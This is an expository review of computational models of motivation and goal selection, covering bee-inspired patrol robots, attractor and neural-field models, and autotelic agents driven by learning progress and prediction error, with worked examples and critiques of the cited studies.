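At u = 1.5, a small lead slowly fades and the robot remains undecided. At u = 5, the lead doubles about every 0.9 time units. The motivation state ends up with about 93% on one gate, 3% on the other and 4% undecided, and the initial lead determines which gate wins. For σ = 8, the change from indecision to choosing a gate occurs at a scaled urgency of about 1.53.

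This sensitivity to value is useful for bees. In *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013) simulated a swarm that had found two equally poor sites. The swarm stayed in deadlock, which left some scouts free to keep searching, and when they found a better third site, the swarm chose it. If the two sites had been equally good, the swarm would have quickly chosen one at random, which is reasonable because it would have gained little by waiting. *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (2017) describes how a swarm that finds nothing better could still break the deadlock, with bees gradually strengthening the stop signal until it crosses the critical value and forces a decision.

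A patrol robot has less reason to wait because no third gate will appear, so deadlock only keeps it from patrolling. Its urgencies do not grow while it waits, so it would need something like the bees' rising stop signal, or a gain that increases with time, to break the deadlock.

### Restoring the feedback

In the full model, the urgencies change as the robot moves. Each urgency is 0.5 at the midpoint, so a gain of 3 gives a scaled urgency of 1.5 there, and a gain of 10 gives 5. If urgency follows distance with no lag, a robot with a gain of 10 doesn't quite break its deadlock, although by the calculation above it should.

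Deadlock can be stable because when motivation for the east gate gets slightly ahead, the robot moves east, which makes the east gate less urgent and the west gate more urgent. Near the midpoint, a lead in motivation grows at a rate of 0.780, while a displacement of the robot's body decays at a rate of 0.804. Without lag, deadlock is stable as long as the displacement decays faster than the lead grows.

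For σ = 8, the two rates become equal at the Hopf bifurcation, at a gain of about 10.9 and a scaled midpoint urgency of about 5.45. At gains between about 3.1 and 10.9, the robot would commit to a gate if its urgencies were held fixed, but it comes to rest at the midpoint if they track its position without delay.

Above the bifurcation, the robot can neither rest at the midpoint nor stay committed to one gate. Suppose it is heading east. The urgency of the east gate falls, so motivation for it leaks away faster and recruits less. Meanwhile, the urgency of the west gate rises, the undecided share starts to flow towards it, and the growing motivation for the west gate suppresses what remains for the east. The robot turns round, and the same process happens in the other direction. When the urgencies are held fixed, the loss of stability creates two new resting states, one per gate, but with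 feedback it creates a cycle.

Lag makes the deadlock much easier to destabilise. At a gain of 10, a lag of little more than 0.004 time units is enough, where one time unit is the time a fully committed robot takes to cover 63% of the remaining distance to its gate. In the simulation with a lag of 0.3 and a gain of only 2.5, the scaled urgency at the midpoint is 1.25. If urgencies were frozen at that level, breaking the deadlock would take a stop signal of about 24.7, three times the actual one, so the cycle in this simulation seems to depend on the lag. Reverdy and Koditschek write that all the evidence suggests the motivation equation must be past its own bifurcation for a patrol to exist. They leave the analysis for later, but their own simulation looks like a counterexample.

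### What they proved

Reverdy and Koditschek proved that the Hopf bifurcation occurs with zero lag and any stop signal above 6. With zero lag and a stop signal below 6, no gain breaks the deadlock. The theorem covers gains close to the critical value, where the cycle is still small.

To analyze larger cycles, they let the lag and the inverse gain both shrink to zero. The robot's six numbers then reduce to its position on the line between the gates and the difference m₁ − m₂. Both stay between −1 and 1, so the system moves inside a square. The only resting state in the interior of the square is the deadlock, which repels nearby paths when σ > 6. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a path in the plane that cannot leave a bounded region or approach a resting state must approach a repeating path, so a cycle exists.

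A real robot has a finite gain and some lag. To extend the result to a real robot, the cycle must attract nearby paths strongly enough to survive a small change in the equations. Reverdy and Koditschek did not prove that it does, but they computed that for σ = 8 a small deviation from the cycle shrinks to about 48% of its size on each lap. If that computation is right, the patrol exists for all sufficiently small lags and sufficiently high gains, though the theorem gives no figure for either.

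None of these results guarantees that the robot reaches the gates. In the limiting system with σ = 8, motivation is evenly split when the robot is about 0.35 from the midpoint, and in numerical solutions it turns back at about 0.36, roughly a third of the way to the gate. With a longer lag, it should travel further. A designer who needs the robot to inspect the gates would have to check separately how far it travels.

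### Patrols by physical robots

Reverdy, Vasilopoulos and Koditschek (2021), in *Motivation dynamics for autonomous composition of navigation tasks*, tested the model on two robots, the four-legged Minitaur and a wheeled Turtlebot with a laser scanner for avoiding obstacles. They ran the Minitaur both indoors and outdoors. Each robot estimated where its two goals were from radio beacons, whose distance readings had a typical error of 10 centimetres. With a stop signal of 10, a gain of 10 and a lag of 1, the robots kept alternating between the goals despite sensor noise, difficult terrain and an inaccurate model of their own movement.

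The demonstrations go beyond the proofs in several ways. The theorems assume a space without obstacles, but the Turtlebot patrolled among them. A lag of 1 is not obviously small. The robots also used plain distance for φ, while the original proofs used half the squared distance. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the design is robust than that the theorem applies to these machines.

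The usual alternative is an automaton that switches between a few discrete modes, such as "go east" and "go west". Reverdy and colleagues argue that it can be hard to say where one mode should end and another begin, especially with noisy sensors. A continuous motivation state needs no such boundaries and lets a robot hedge by moving towards both goals. However, engineers have tools that turn a written specification into an automaton that provably satisfies it, and nothing comparable exists for motivation dynamics. The approach also requires actions that can be blended, such as driving in different directions, so it doesn't suit discrete choices such as which gear to use.

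Reverdy and colleagues also simulated a single choice, in which a robot had to drive to whichever of two goals a very noisy signal indicated. The automaton stood still while it accumulated evidence using the sequential probability ratio test, a standard statistical procedure. The robot with motivation dynamics used the running evidence for each goal as that goal's urgency, so it started moving while evidence was still accumulating. Over 1,000 runs, it reached the correct goal 59.7% of the time and took 165.6 time units on average. An automaton with 60% accuracy needed 405.5 units to classify the signal and another 3.16 to drive to the goal.

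Reverdy and colleagues attribute the saving to anticipation, but moving early can save at most the driving time, about 3 units out of 409. As they point out, the sequential test is also the fastest possible for a given accuracy, so a robot with the same evidence should not match it in less than half the time. The test's formula implies that the best possible accuracy after an average of 165.6 units is about 56%. The standard error over 1,000 runs is about 1.5 percentage points, so the 59.7% may be partly luck. Most likely the robot saves time by committing on less evidence, which makes it somewhat less accurate.

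### Landscapes with wells

In the patrol robot, motives suppress each other through the stop signal. Jimenez-Rodriguez, Prescott and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for resolving motivational conflict via attractor dynamics*, do without direct suppression. In their model, the motivation state is a single number ρ that behaves like a ball in a hilly landscape, with one well for each motive. Suppose eating is at ρ = 0 and drinking at ρ = 1, with D₁ the hunger drive and D₂ the thirst drive. The height of the landscape is

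$$W(\rho) = \rho^2(1-\rho)^2 + D_1\rho^2 + D_2(1-\rho)^2$$

The ball rolls downhill while random noise, which Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues call arousal, shakes it. Hunger and thirst are both homeostatic drives. Hunger raises the ground at the drinking end, and thirst raises it at the eating end.

This agent can switch from eating to drinking in two ways. If it is not hungry and its thirst keeps growing, the well for eating gets shallower and disappears in a bifurcation at D₂ = 1/8, so the ball rolls into the well for drinking. Noise can also push the ball over the barrier while both wells still exist, so the agent switches even though its needs have not changed. Biologists have seen animals alternate between two activities in bouts of fairly constant average length, and this kind of noise could explain that pattern.

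The average wait for such a jump grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the variance of the noise. With both drives at zero, the barrier is 1/16 high. In one simulation, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues set the noise at 0.12. By their formula, halving the noise would make the average wait about 450,000 times as long. It is therefore hard for a designer to control timing by adjusting the noise, because a small error could produce an agent that almost never switches or one that hardly settles.

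As two equal drives, D₁ and D₂, rise together, the two wells move towards each other and merge at the centre. The agent then *dithers*, equally inclined towards both actions. Differentiating the formula shows that the wells merge when both drives reach 1/4, although the condition printed in the article gives 1/2. In the bee model, by contrast, the agent is undecided when both urgencies are low and commits firmly to one option when both are high. An experiment on animals that are both very hungry and very thirsty could therefore help to decide between the two mechanisms.

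Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues tested their model only in simulation. As thirst increased, their agent started drinking sooner and drank for longer, as rats do. They also simulated a small vehicle that was comfortable in a warm area but had to enter a cold one to eat. It set out for the food and turned back several times, completing the trip only once it was hungry enough. For a while its two wells merged, which the researchers compare to ambivalence in animals. The simulations matched the general pattern of animal behaviour, but the researchers did not fit the model to measurements.

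The model places all motives on a line, so an agent with three motives could pass from the first to the third only through the second. Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues treat this ordering as a testable prediction. If it is right, the irrelevant behaviours that animals sometimes show when in conflict, such as grooming in the middle of a fight, should follow a fixed pattern in each species.

### Intentions that end themselves

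The patrol robot has no representation of having finished a task. Its commitment to a gate fades as the distance shrinks, which is why it can turn back long before it arrives. Tekülve and Schöner (2024), in *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, address this problem with neural fields, which are equations for the average activity of populations of neurons. A field assigns an activation a to every point x along some dimension, such as colour:

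$$\tau\,\dot{a}(x,t) = -a(x,t) + h + \sum_i s_i(x,t) + \int \omega(x - x')\,f(a(x',t))\,dx'$$

Without input, activation falls back to a negative resting level h. The terms sᵢ are inputs from sensors or other fields. The function f is close to 0 for activations below zero and close to 1 above it, so only points with positive activation influence the others. These points excite their neighbours and inhibit points further away through the weights ω. If the input at some point is strong enough, activation there crosses zero, neighbouring points begin to reinforce one another, and a stable peak forms. A peak at "blue", for instance, can represent the intention to paint something blue.

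A single node, which is a field without a dimension, shows why the peak is stable. Suppose its resting level is −5 and it excites itself with a strength of 4 while it is active. It needs an input of 5 to switch on, but then stays on until the input drops below 1. With a self-excitation of 6, it would stay on with no input at all, as a kind of working memory. This protects an intention from noise and competing inputs, but it means the system needs a dedicated mechanism to end the intention.

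Tekülve and Schöner pair every intention with a *condition of satisfaction*, a field that receives a prediction of what the robot will perceive when it succeeds. If perception matches the prediction, the field forms a peak, which destabilises the intention and lets the next one begin. The robot can therefore take as long as it needs to complete an action, and does not move on merely because it is close to succeeding.

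They tested the design in a simulated toy world, where a robot vehicle with an arm moved among cubes that served as paint buckets or canvases. The robot learned which colour resulted from putting a given paint on a canvas of a given colour. When it had a desire for a particular colour, it used what it had learned to choose a bucket and a canvas, then drove, pointed, picked up paint and applied it. The demonstration shows that one kind of equation can start, sustain and end a chain of actions that serve a goal. It doesn't show how well the approach would work in a richer environment, since someone has to design the fields and connections for every additional feature.

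### Thresholds that adapt

A robot with a fixed amount of hysteresis may be too stubborn in one environment and too fickle in another. Amorim, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold Decision-Making Dynamics Adaptive to Physical Constraints and Changing Environment*, make the amount adjustable. They borrow a model of how opinions form and apply it to a single agent that chooses between two tasks:

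$$\dot{z} = -d\,z + \kappa\tanh(z) + b$$

The opinion z is positive if the agent favours task 1 and negative if it favours task 2. The damping d pulls the opinion back to neutral, while the "attention" κ determines how strongly the opinion reinforces itself. The input b is evidence for one task or the other. If κ is less than d and b is zero, the agent stays neutral. If κ is greater than d, neutrality becomes unstable and the agent adopts one of two opinions.

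The agent then keeps that opinion until the evidence against it passes a threshold that depends on κ. With d = 1, an agent that favours task 1 switches when b falls below about −0.02 if κ = 1.1, and below about −0.10 if κ = 1.3. A modest increase in attention therefore means the agent needs about five times as much contrary evidence to switch. A designer can make κ depend on conditions, so that the agent is persistent when switching carries a large penalty and flexible when the environment changes quickly.

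Amorim and colleagues also link the opinion to the agent's movement. When an opinion weakens, the agent starts moving towards the line between the two work areas, and its position in turn affects its opinion. They prove that this makes the switching threshold depend on how the agent can move, so a slow robot and a fast one would switch at different points even with the same attention settings.

In the most practical of the applications, Amorim and colleagues simulated robots that collected rubbish from two patches, but did not run the experiment on physical robots. Each robot tracked its own efficiency, which determined b. As a patch got cleaner, the robots there became less efficient and some of them left for the other. The robots did not have to communicate, because each could detect the effect of the others' work on its own results.

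### Who supplies the tasks

All these models explain how an agent chooses among motives it already has. Reverdy and Koditschek gave their robot two gates, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues gave theirs two wells, and Amorim and colleagues assigned the two patches. Experience changes which task is in control but never adds a task, which is the main limitation of the view as an account of where goals come from.

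Designers can add more tasks by hand, but doing so changes the dynamics. *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* (2016) analyses a swarm choosing among three equally good sites. When signalling between the bees is weak, the swarm stays in deadlock, and when it is strong, the swarm always picks a site. In an intermediate range, deadlock and decision are both stable, so the outcome depends on the swarm's initial state. The bee equations have no such range with two equal options, so designers could not assume that the two-gate calculation holds for three.

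Reverdy and Koditschek propose to avoid this by arranging tasks in a binary tree, so that each contest has only two sides. One contest might decide between patrolling and recharging, and another might decide which gate to patrol, east or west. They leave open how the lower contests should pass information to the higher ones. The designer would also have to choose how to group the tasks. This could matter because the west gate competes directly with the east gate, but competes with recharging only as part of patrolling.

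Sensors offer some openness. In the robot experiments, outside signals could change the urgency of a task, so a robot could interrupt its rounds when it detected something unusual, but only if the designer had provided a task for responding to it. Neural fields go somewhat further, since a peak can form anywhere along a dimension. A robot with a colour field can intend to produce a shade that nobody listed in advance, and Tekülve and Schöner's robot also learns how to obtain the intended colour. But it cannot develop an interest in anything other than colour without a field for it.

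*The sensorimotor loop as a dynamical system* (2015) studies a ball-shaped robot whose internal engine is coupled to its surroundings through its own sensors. The designer does not list the robot's behaviours. Within a certain range of one control parameter, the engine would stay still on its own, but feedback from the environment starts it and the ball rolls. The robot has several stable patterns of movement, including rolling steadily in one direction and rocking back and forth. While it is rocking, a very small change in the control parameters can send it left or right, depending on when the change occurs. This sensitivity could be a basis for exploration.

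These patterns are limit cycles that arise from the interaction of body, controller and ground. They would give a motivation system a repertoire of movements that nobody had to specify, but movements are not goals. A disturbed ball may return to its rhythm without trying to bring about any state of the world, and nothing in the equations makes rolling left worth more than rolling right. To turn these movements into goals, the agent would have to learn what they can achieve and learn to value some of the results.

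## The view that goals grow out of learning

Researchers in developmental robotics, who model machines on how infants learn, try to build agents that discover what they can achieve and choose their goals accordingly. They call such agents *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, defines them as agents that generate their own goals and learning signals, which excludes agents trained on goals from outside, however many they can pursue.

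### One round of practice

*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes an autotelic agent with three parts: a probability distribution from which it samples goals, a policy that takes the current goal as an input, and a reward function that also depends on the goal. If the agent also keeps a record of how it is doing on each goal, it can run this loop:

1. The agent samples a goal g.
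2. It acts for one episode, using the policy π(a|s, g).
3. It scores the result with the goal's own reward function. The simplest version, which Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, uses, gives 1 if the agent is in the goal state and 0 otherwise.
4. It updates its policy and value estimates with ordinary reinforcement learning.
5. It updates its *learning progress* on that goal, for example by subtracting its earlier success rate from its recent one.
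6. It makes goals with more progress more likely, and samples again.

Suppose a robot arm has three goals for a cube: touching it, pushing it into a tray, and stacking it on another cube. Its success rate has stayed at 95% for touching and 0% for stacking, but has risen from 40% to 55% for pushing. Learning progress is therefore 0 for touching and stacking, and 15 percentage points for pushing. An agent that followed success would practise touching, and one that looked for the hardest goal would practise stacking. An agent that followed learning progress would practise pushing, because that is the only goal at which it is improving.

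Now suppose the robot picks a goal at random in 10% of rounds and in proportion to progress in the other 90%. Its practice might shift like this:

| | Touch | Push | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, early on | 95% → 95% | 40% → 55% | 0% → 0% |
| Share of the next practice | 3% | 93% | 3% |
| Success, later | 95% → 95% | 90% → 94% | 0% → 6% |
| Share of the next practice | 3% | 39% | 57% |
| Success, later still | 95% → 95% | 94% → 95% | 20% → 34% |
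| Share of the next practice | 3% | 9% | 87% |

The robot moved from pushing to stacking without being told to. Its motivation to push fell as it mastered pushing, and its motivation to stack rose once it began to succeed at stacking. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes this as a curriculum that the agent makes for itself, using old skills to learn new ones.

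But learning progress doesn't explain the first few successes at stacking, which the example depends on. Those have to come from the random 10%, from skills that carry over from pushing, or from luck. This agent can't distinguish an impossible goal from one just a step beyond its ability, because its success rate is 0% on both.

People seem to choose goals in a similar way. Molinaro and Collins review experiments in which people moved to harder tasks as they improved on easier ones and avoided tasks that were too simple or impossible. Their choices reflected both their progress and their current performance. People also tend to return to tasks at which they have succeeded, which an agent that chose tasks only by progress would not do.

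### The noisy television

Rewarding learning progress was meant to fix a problem with a simpler idea, rewarding an agent for whatever it fails to predict. Suppose an agent can look at a still picture, a swinging lamp or a television showing random static, and tries to predict what it will see next. It is wrong about the picture 5% of the time. Its error rate for the lamp has fallen from 60% to 45% as it learned the rhythm. It is always wrong about the static. These are the same numbers as in the robot arm example, given as failure rates instead of success rates.

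If the reward equals the error rate, the agent gets 1 per look at the static, 0.45 at the lamp and 0.05 at the picture. The lamp becomes less rewarding as the agent watches it, but the static stays just as surprising, so the agent ends up watching the television permanently. This is the *noisy-television problem*. If the reward is the fall in error, the agent gets 0.15 for the lamp and nothing for the static or the picture. Gershman credits this insight to Oudeyer and colleagues, who in 2007 built an agent that sought out situations where it expected its squared error to fall. Their algorithm divided the space of situations into regions, each with its own predictor, so that the agent could track its progress in each region separately.

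The reply works in theory because it assumes the error rates are known exactly, but a real agent has to estimate them from a limited number of tries. If the robot arm tried pushing 20 times before and 20 times after, its rise from 40% to 55% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

Pure chance can also look like progress. Suppose the agent calls coin tosses and compares its success rate over the last 20 calls with its rate over the 20 before. The two rates will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, although there is nothing to learn. An agent that responds to the size of the change, whatever its direction, would find calling coin tosses nearly as attractive as pushing the cube. Responding to falls as well as rises may still be useful, because a falling success rate can reveal a skill the agent is forgetting and should practise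 again. Comparing batches of 200 calls reduces the average difference to about 4 points, but the agent then takes ten times as long to notice real progress.

Gershman considers noisy errors in what the agent senses the main difficulty for this approach, and describes two ways around it. In one, Pathak and colleagues had the agent predict its own actions instead of its sensations. The static on the television reveals nothing about what the agent just did, so the agent ignores it. This should help less if the agent can change the channel, because its actions then affect what is on the screen.

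The other way is to measure competence at a task. Schembri and colleagues built an agent with several "experts", each of which learned its own way of acting, and a selector that put one in charge. During a "childhood" phase, the selector's reward was the temporal-difference error of the expert it had chosen, so it learned to pick experts that were likely to improve. Random images do not directly disturb this measure, because it concerns the reward the expert obtains, not the images it sees.

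### When to take up a goal and when to drop it

An agent that recalculated its progress after every attempt could switch goals because of noise. In *Tracking Emotions*, Schillaci, Ciria and Lara (2020) propose rules for how long the agent should stay with a goal. They simulated a camera that two motors moved over a desk with objects on it, using 24,964 images that a real robot had taken 5 millimetres apart. A neural network compressed each image into 32 numbers. The agent's goals were nine points in this 32-dimensional space, and in some versions the goals moved as the camera gathered new views.

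The agent learned two further networks. Its *inverse model* output a camera position for a desired view, and its *forward model* predicted the view from a given position. After each attempt at a goal, the agent recorded the distance between the goal and the predicted view as its error, and fitted a straight line to the recent errors for that goal. It chose the goal whose errors were falling fastest. It dropped a goal when the line became nearly flat or turned upwards, but usually not before 50 attempts. Like hysteresis in the patrol robot, this delay helps prevent the agent from switching goals too often.

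A slower process ran above this one. Every 40 steps, the agent tested its forward model on 200 stored images. If its overall error was rising, it looked further back into the history of each goal, up to 50 attempts instead of 10, and added more random noise to its movements. If the overall error was falling, it shortened its memory and moved more precisely. In one run, the overall error began rising about halfway through. The noise increased, and the error later fell, probably because the larger movements got the agent out of a dead end.

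Schillaci and colleagues compared eight versions of the agent, with five runs of 5,000 steps each. The versions differed in whether the goals were fixed or moving, whether the noise was fixed or adaptive, and whether the agent made a random movement 3% of the time or never. The version with moving goals, adaptive noise and random movements learned best, while the version with none of these learned worst and ended with a less accurate forward model than it started with. The researchers treat fixed goals and fixed noise with random movements as the standard approach, and the version with moving goals and adaptive noise beat it even without random movements.

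All eight versions chose goals by how fast their errors were falling, so the experiment cannot show that this works better than choosing goals at random. It does suggest that moving goals and adaptive noise help. The agent also scored each goal by comparing it with the predicted view instead of what the camera recorded, so a mistaken forward model could make a goal look almost achieved.

Schillaci and colleagues connect their design to a theory of emotion in which faster progress than expected feels good, while slower progress causes frustration and leads people to give up. Their agent used a fixed threshold for the slope instead of an expected rate of progress, so the results do not test that theory.

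In *Dynamic Neural Curiosity Enhances Learning Flexibility for Autonomous Goal Discovery*, Houbre and Pieters (2024) object to central systems that monitor every goal and decide which to pursue, because such systems leave the decision unexplained. Their model makes the choice with neural fields, the equations that Tekülve and Schöner used for intentions. Their simulated robot arm started with no goals. It pushed an object from various sides, and each new direction in which the object moved became a goal. Pushes that produced nothing new gradually reduced the robot's drive to explore, a process called *habituation*, and the robot then began to practise the goals it had found. When habituation built up half as fast, the robot found about 1.5 times as many goals with a cube, 1.7 times as many with a ball and twice as many with a cylinder.

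During practice, the goals competed in a field, where each goal's activation depended mainly on its learning progress. A newly discovered goal has no progress yet, so Houbre and Pieters also counted a small part of its prediction error, which gets practice started without random choices. A *persistence* setting determined how many attempts the robot made at a goal before choosing again. With a second setting, *error inhibition*, unsuccessful attempts left a trace that made the robot less likely to return to the same goal for a while.

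They ran each setting 20 times per object, with the same four goals of pushing it up, down, left or right. The ball was the hardest object because a small error in the arm's position sends it in the wrong direction. With error inhibition, the time to learn to push the ball right fell from about 5,000 to 3,000 seconds, and to push it down from about 3,900 to 2,000. But the same setting slowed learning for the cube and the cylinder, by about 250 seconds for the cylinder. More persistence also helped with the ball, though less than inhibition did, and made little difference with the cube.

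It makes sense that breaks help with a hard goal and only interrupt an easy one. However, Houbre and Pieters measured how long a goal took by when its learning progress fell almost to zero, which would also happen if the robot stopped improving before it had mastered the push. They compared different settings of their own model but did not test it against other methods of choosing goals. They also set persistence and inhibition by hand, and hope a later version of the robot will adjust them to the object.

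The fields have the unplanned effect of making similar goals suppress each other. If the robot has discovered two directions only a few degrees apart, it practises the one with the larger error and slowly forgets the other. This could help an agent acquire varied skills before it refines any of them.

### Goal choice as a decision problem

Molinaro and Collins suggest that choosing a goal is a decision like any other, one level above the choice of actions. In Gershman's mathematical version, the agent's "action" at the upper level is to select a goal, which sets the reward function for the level below. The upper level needs its own criterion for choosing goals, because if it simply maximised value, the agent would keep choosing the nearest goal it could already achieve.

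Gershman proposes that the agent maximise its *expected prediction error*, the discounted sum of the temporal-difference errors it can expect while it pursues the goal:

$$U_g(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\delta_t\right] = V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$$

V is the return the agent would get from pursuing goal g with its current policy, and V̂ is the agent's estimate of that return. The estimate has to stay fixed, or nearly fixed, during the calculation. The intermediate estimates cancel in the sum, as the intermediate drives do when a homeostatic agent does not discount future rewards.

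If we ignore discounting and count each success as 1, touching is worth 0.95 to the robot arm. The robot expects 0.95, so its expected prediction error is 0. Stacking also scores 0, because the robot expects 0 and would get 0. If the robot still expects 0.40 from pushing but would now get 0.55, pushing scores 0.15, the highest of the three, as it did under learning progress.

The two measures differ when the agent is too optimistic. If the robot expected 0.70 from pushing, the score would be −0.15, and it would stay away. An agent motivated by the size of its errors, regardless of sign, would be drawn to pushing. Gershman counts this as an advantage of the signed score, since an agent that ignores the sign might spend a lot of time in unpleasant states. But an optimistic agent that avoids disappointment doesn't find out that its expectations were wrong.

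He also wants a standard that the agent cannot satisfy by deceiving itself. An agent that can pick its own reward function might declare every state wonderful. With expected prediction error it would gain nothing, because its expectations would soon be just as high. It could still keep itself pleasantly surprised by learning slowly, and to discourage this Gershman gives ordinary value some weight α:

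$$\alpha V_g + (1-\alpha)\,U_g = V_g - (1-\alpha)\hat V_g$$

Touching then scores 0.95α, and pushing scores 0.15 + 0.40α. Pushing scores higher when α is below about 0.27, and above that the robot goes back to touching the cube. A moderate α might explain why people enjoy progress but also return to what they are good at.

Gershman reports no experiment with an artificial agent and says that the proposal is not yet a practical algorithm. His evidence comes from existing research on people and animals. In a gambling task, for example, people's reported well-being closely followed their recent prediction errors. In other studies, people preferred rising payments to falling ones even when the rising payments added up to less. In an experiment with young children, researchers hung pencils on a wall, some within easy reach and others reachable only by jumping. Most children who had to fetch a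 pencil took an easy one, but children told to play tended to jump.

People at risk of Huntington's disease often avoid genetic tests, and Gershman's explanation is that their estimates are optimistic, so a test could only lower them. Pigeons, by contrast, choose an option that rewards them half as often if coloured lights announce the outcome in advance, which he explains by assuming that their estimates are pessimistic. Both explanations may be right, but unless the estimates are measured separately, the theory could be made to fit either behaviour, so this evidence is weak support for it.

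Gershman also mentions Bruce Masters, who holds the record for the most pubs visited, 46,495, as an example of how doggedly people pursue arbitrary goals. His persistence is hard to explain as an attempt to reduce prediction error, since little error probably remained after the first few thousand pubs.

In practice, the agent also has to guess the error in its estimate of what a goal will yield. If it knew the exact yield, it could correct the estimate and no error would remain. It has to base this guess on recent experience, so the problem of noisy progress estimates arises again.

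### How a goal shapes the agent's states

In all these models, the agent's description of the world, such as 32 numbers for an image, does not depend on its current goal. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) argues that it should. The paper draws on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group things under a concept because the things serve the same purpose. For example, various objects are "cups" to someone who wants to drink from them.

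In their framework, an *experience* is a sequence of observations and actions, and a policy determines a probability distribution over experiences. A goal is a ranking of these distributions. Two distributions belong to the same *telic state* if neither ranks above the other. Amir and colleagues give the example of a person who can walk to a park by six routes. If all that matters is reaching the park, the six routes form one state. If the person also wants coffee, they split into two states, one for the routes that pass the café and one for the rest. Changing the goal therefore changes the states, even though the streets stay the same.

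Some evidence from brain imaging supports this. Molinaro and Collins describe a study in which people imagined using various objects either to anchor a boat or to start a fire. Activity in several cortical areas reflected how useful an object was for the current goal rather than which object it was. An artificial agent that worked this way would have to redefine its states when it generated a new goal, and its stored value estimates for the old states might not carry over.

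An agent cannot detect tiny differences in probability, so Amir and colleagues allow a tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, a policy that succeeds 40% of the time counts as equivalent to one that succeeds 48% of the time, and the 48% policy counts as equivalent to one at 56%, but the 40% and 56% policies count as different. Such policies therefore cannot be sorted into separate states, a problem the paper does not discuss. Its worked example avoids this by using fixed cut-offs instead.

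The framework also suggests where goals come from, without the circularity between goals and values that Molinaro and Collins accept. A higher standard, such as Gershman's, would avoid the circularity too, but its own origin would need explaining. Amir and colleagues suggest that an agent judge a goal by the states the goal creates, and prefer goals for which it can reach all of those states through a series of small changes to its policy. By this test, checkmate is a poor goal at the start of a chess game because few players can plan that far ahead, and controlling the centre of the board is a better one.

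One example is an agent that takes 30 random steps along a line. Its goal is to end up in one region and avoid another, and it can only change its policy by a limited amount at a time. When the desired region moves too far away to reach, an algorithm inserts an intermediate state. The agent has in effect generated a subgoal, which it aims for first and from which it can then reach the original region.

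However, the desired region seems to remain within reach according to the paper's formulas. The policy can change by up to 1 bit per step, and a change of about 0.15 bits would be enough. The example therefore shows how the algorithm splits a state, but it doesn't show that this agent needed the split.

A more basic objection is that an agent could pass the test by wanting nothing. If it ranks all experiences equally, there is only one telic state and the agent is already in it. Something else has to make the agent care about finer distinctions. Amir and colleagues describe a trade-off between fine distinctions and the effort of acting on them, but don't say what should determine the balance. They predict, but have not tested, that agents with telic states would learn faster than standard learners on some tasks, such as visiting several places in order and within certain times to obtain food.

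### Goals in language

The nine views and four directions in the robot experiments are few enough for an agent to practise each goal many times. Language allows far more goals, since a handful of verbs and objects combine into thousands of instructions. An agent would need 400,000 attempts to compare two batches of 20 for each of 10,000 goals, and its early measurements would be out of date long before it finished.

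Earlier work, starting with a system called GLAM in 2023, trained large language models through reinforcement learning in interactive environments. The resulting agents generalised well across language tasks but had no way to choose what to practise from a large space of goals. *MAGELLAN* (2025) gives such an agent the ability to predict its own learning progress, which it uses to make that choice. In principle, a predictor can apply what it has learned about one goal to similar goals. If the agent is getting better at watering one kind of plant, it could expect progress with another kind that it has never tried. Such predictions could also be systematically wrong, for example if two instructions use similar words but require very different skills.

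Teodorescu and Yuan consider the representation of goals especially important in autotelic agents. An agent can only sample goals that its representation can express. This limit was severe in the robot experiments, where Houbre and Pieters's arm discovered its own goals, but every one was a direction in which a coloured object could move. A language-based agent could express many more goals, including nonsensical or impossible ones, so it would need a reliable way to recognise and reject these.

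In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, two agents choose their own goals in a shared environment and can exchange messages to coordinate their choices. When a goal requires both agents, one can fail because the other has chosen a different goal. Its success rate then depends on whether they chose the same goal as well as on its own skill, so it may abandon a goal it was about to master.

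Even when measured perfectly, learning progress doesn't depend on whether a skill is useful. A robot rewarded for learning progress would practise stacking cubes and spilling paint equally if it were improving at both equally fast. Researchers usually address this by restricting the goals or adding an external reward, but some look for a single objective that would make an agent both explore and look after itself, such as keeping as much influence as possible over its own future.

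## The view that one fixed objective produces all drives and goals

A homeostatic agent needs set points, and an agent that follows learning progress needs a reason to care about progress. Moreno-Bote and colleagues see an infinite regress here. If a theorist explains an animal's varied behaviour with several reward functions that take turns, such as one for food and one for company, something has to determine which one is active. If that is a higher reward function, something else has to determine when the higher one applies, and so on. They call this the "homungoalus" problem, after the homunculus, an imaginary little man in the head who is supposed to explain how a person sees, but who would need another little man in his own head.

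On this view, an animal has a single objective that never changes. It produces temporary drives, such as thirst, which in turn produce temporary goals, such as reaching a well. A drive disappears once the animal satisfies it, but the objective remains and keeps producing new drives.

Maximising a fixed reward is also a single permanent objective, but Moreno-Bote and colleagues object that the designer has to choose the reward arbitrarily. The designer of a dish-washing robot must weigh speed against breakages, noise and energy use. If the robot moves to a student canteen with no delicate glasses, the weights the designer chose will be wrong, and it may be too late to change them. An objective not tied to any task would avoid this problem. It might also explain why animals explore when they need nothing, which homeostatic drives alone do not explain.

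### Keeping many paths open

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose such an objective. Under their *maximum occupancy principle*, an agent tries to make its future actions and states as varied as possible. Variety is measurable as *entropy*, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each option. With n equally likely options, the entropy is ln n, which is 0 for one option, about 0.69 for two and 1.39 for four. The value of a state is the discounted sum of two entropies:

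$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(H(A\mid s_t) + \beta\,H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\Big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right]$$

H(A | s) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state s. H(S′ | s, a) is the entropy of the next state after action a, and β is the weight on this second entropy.

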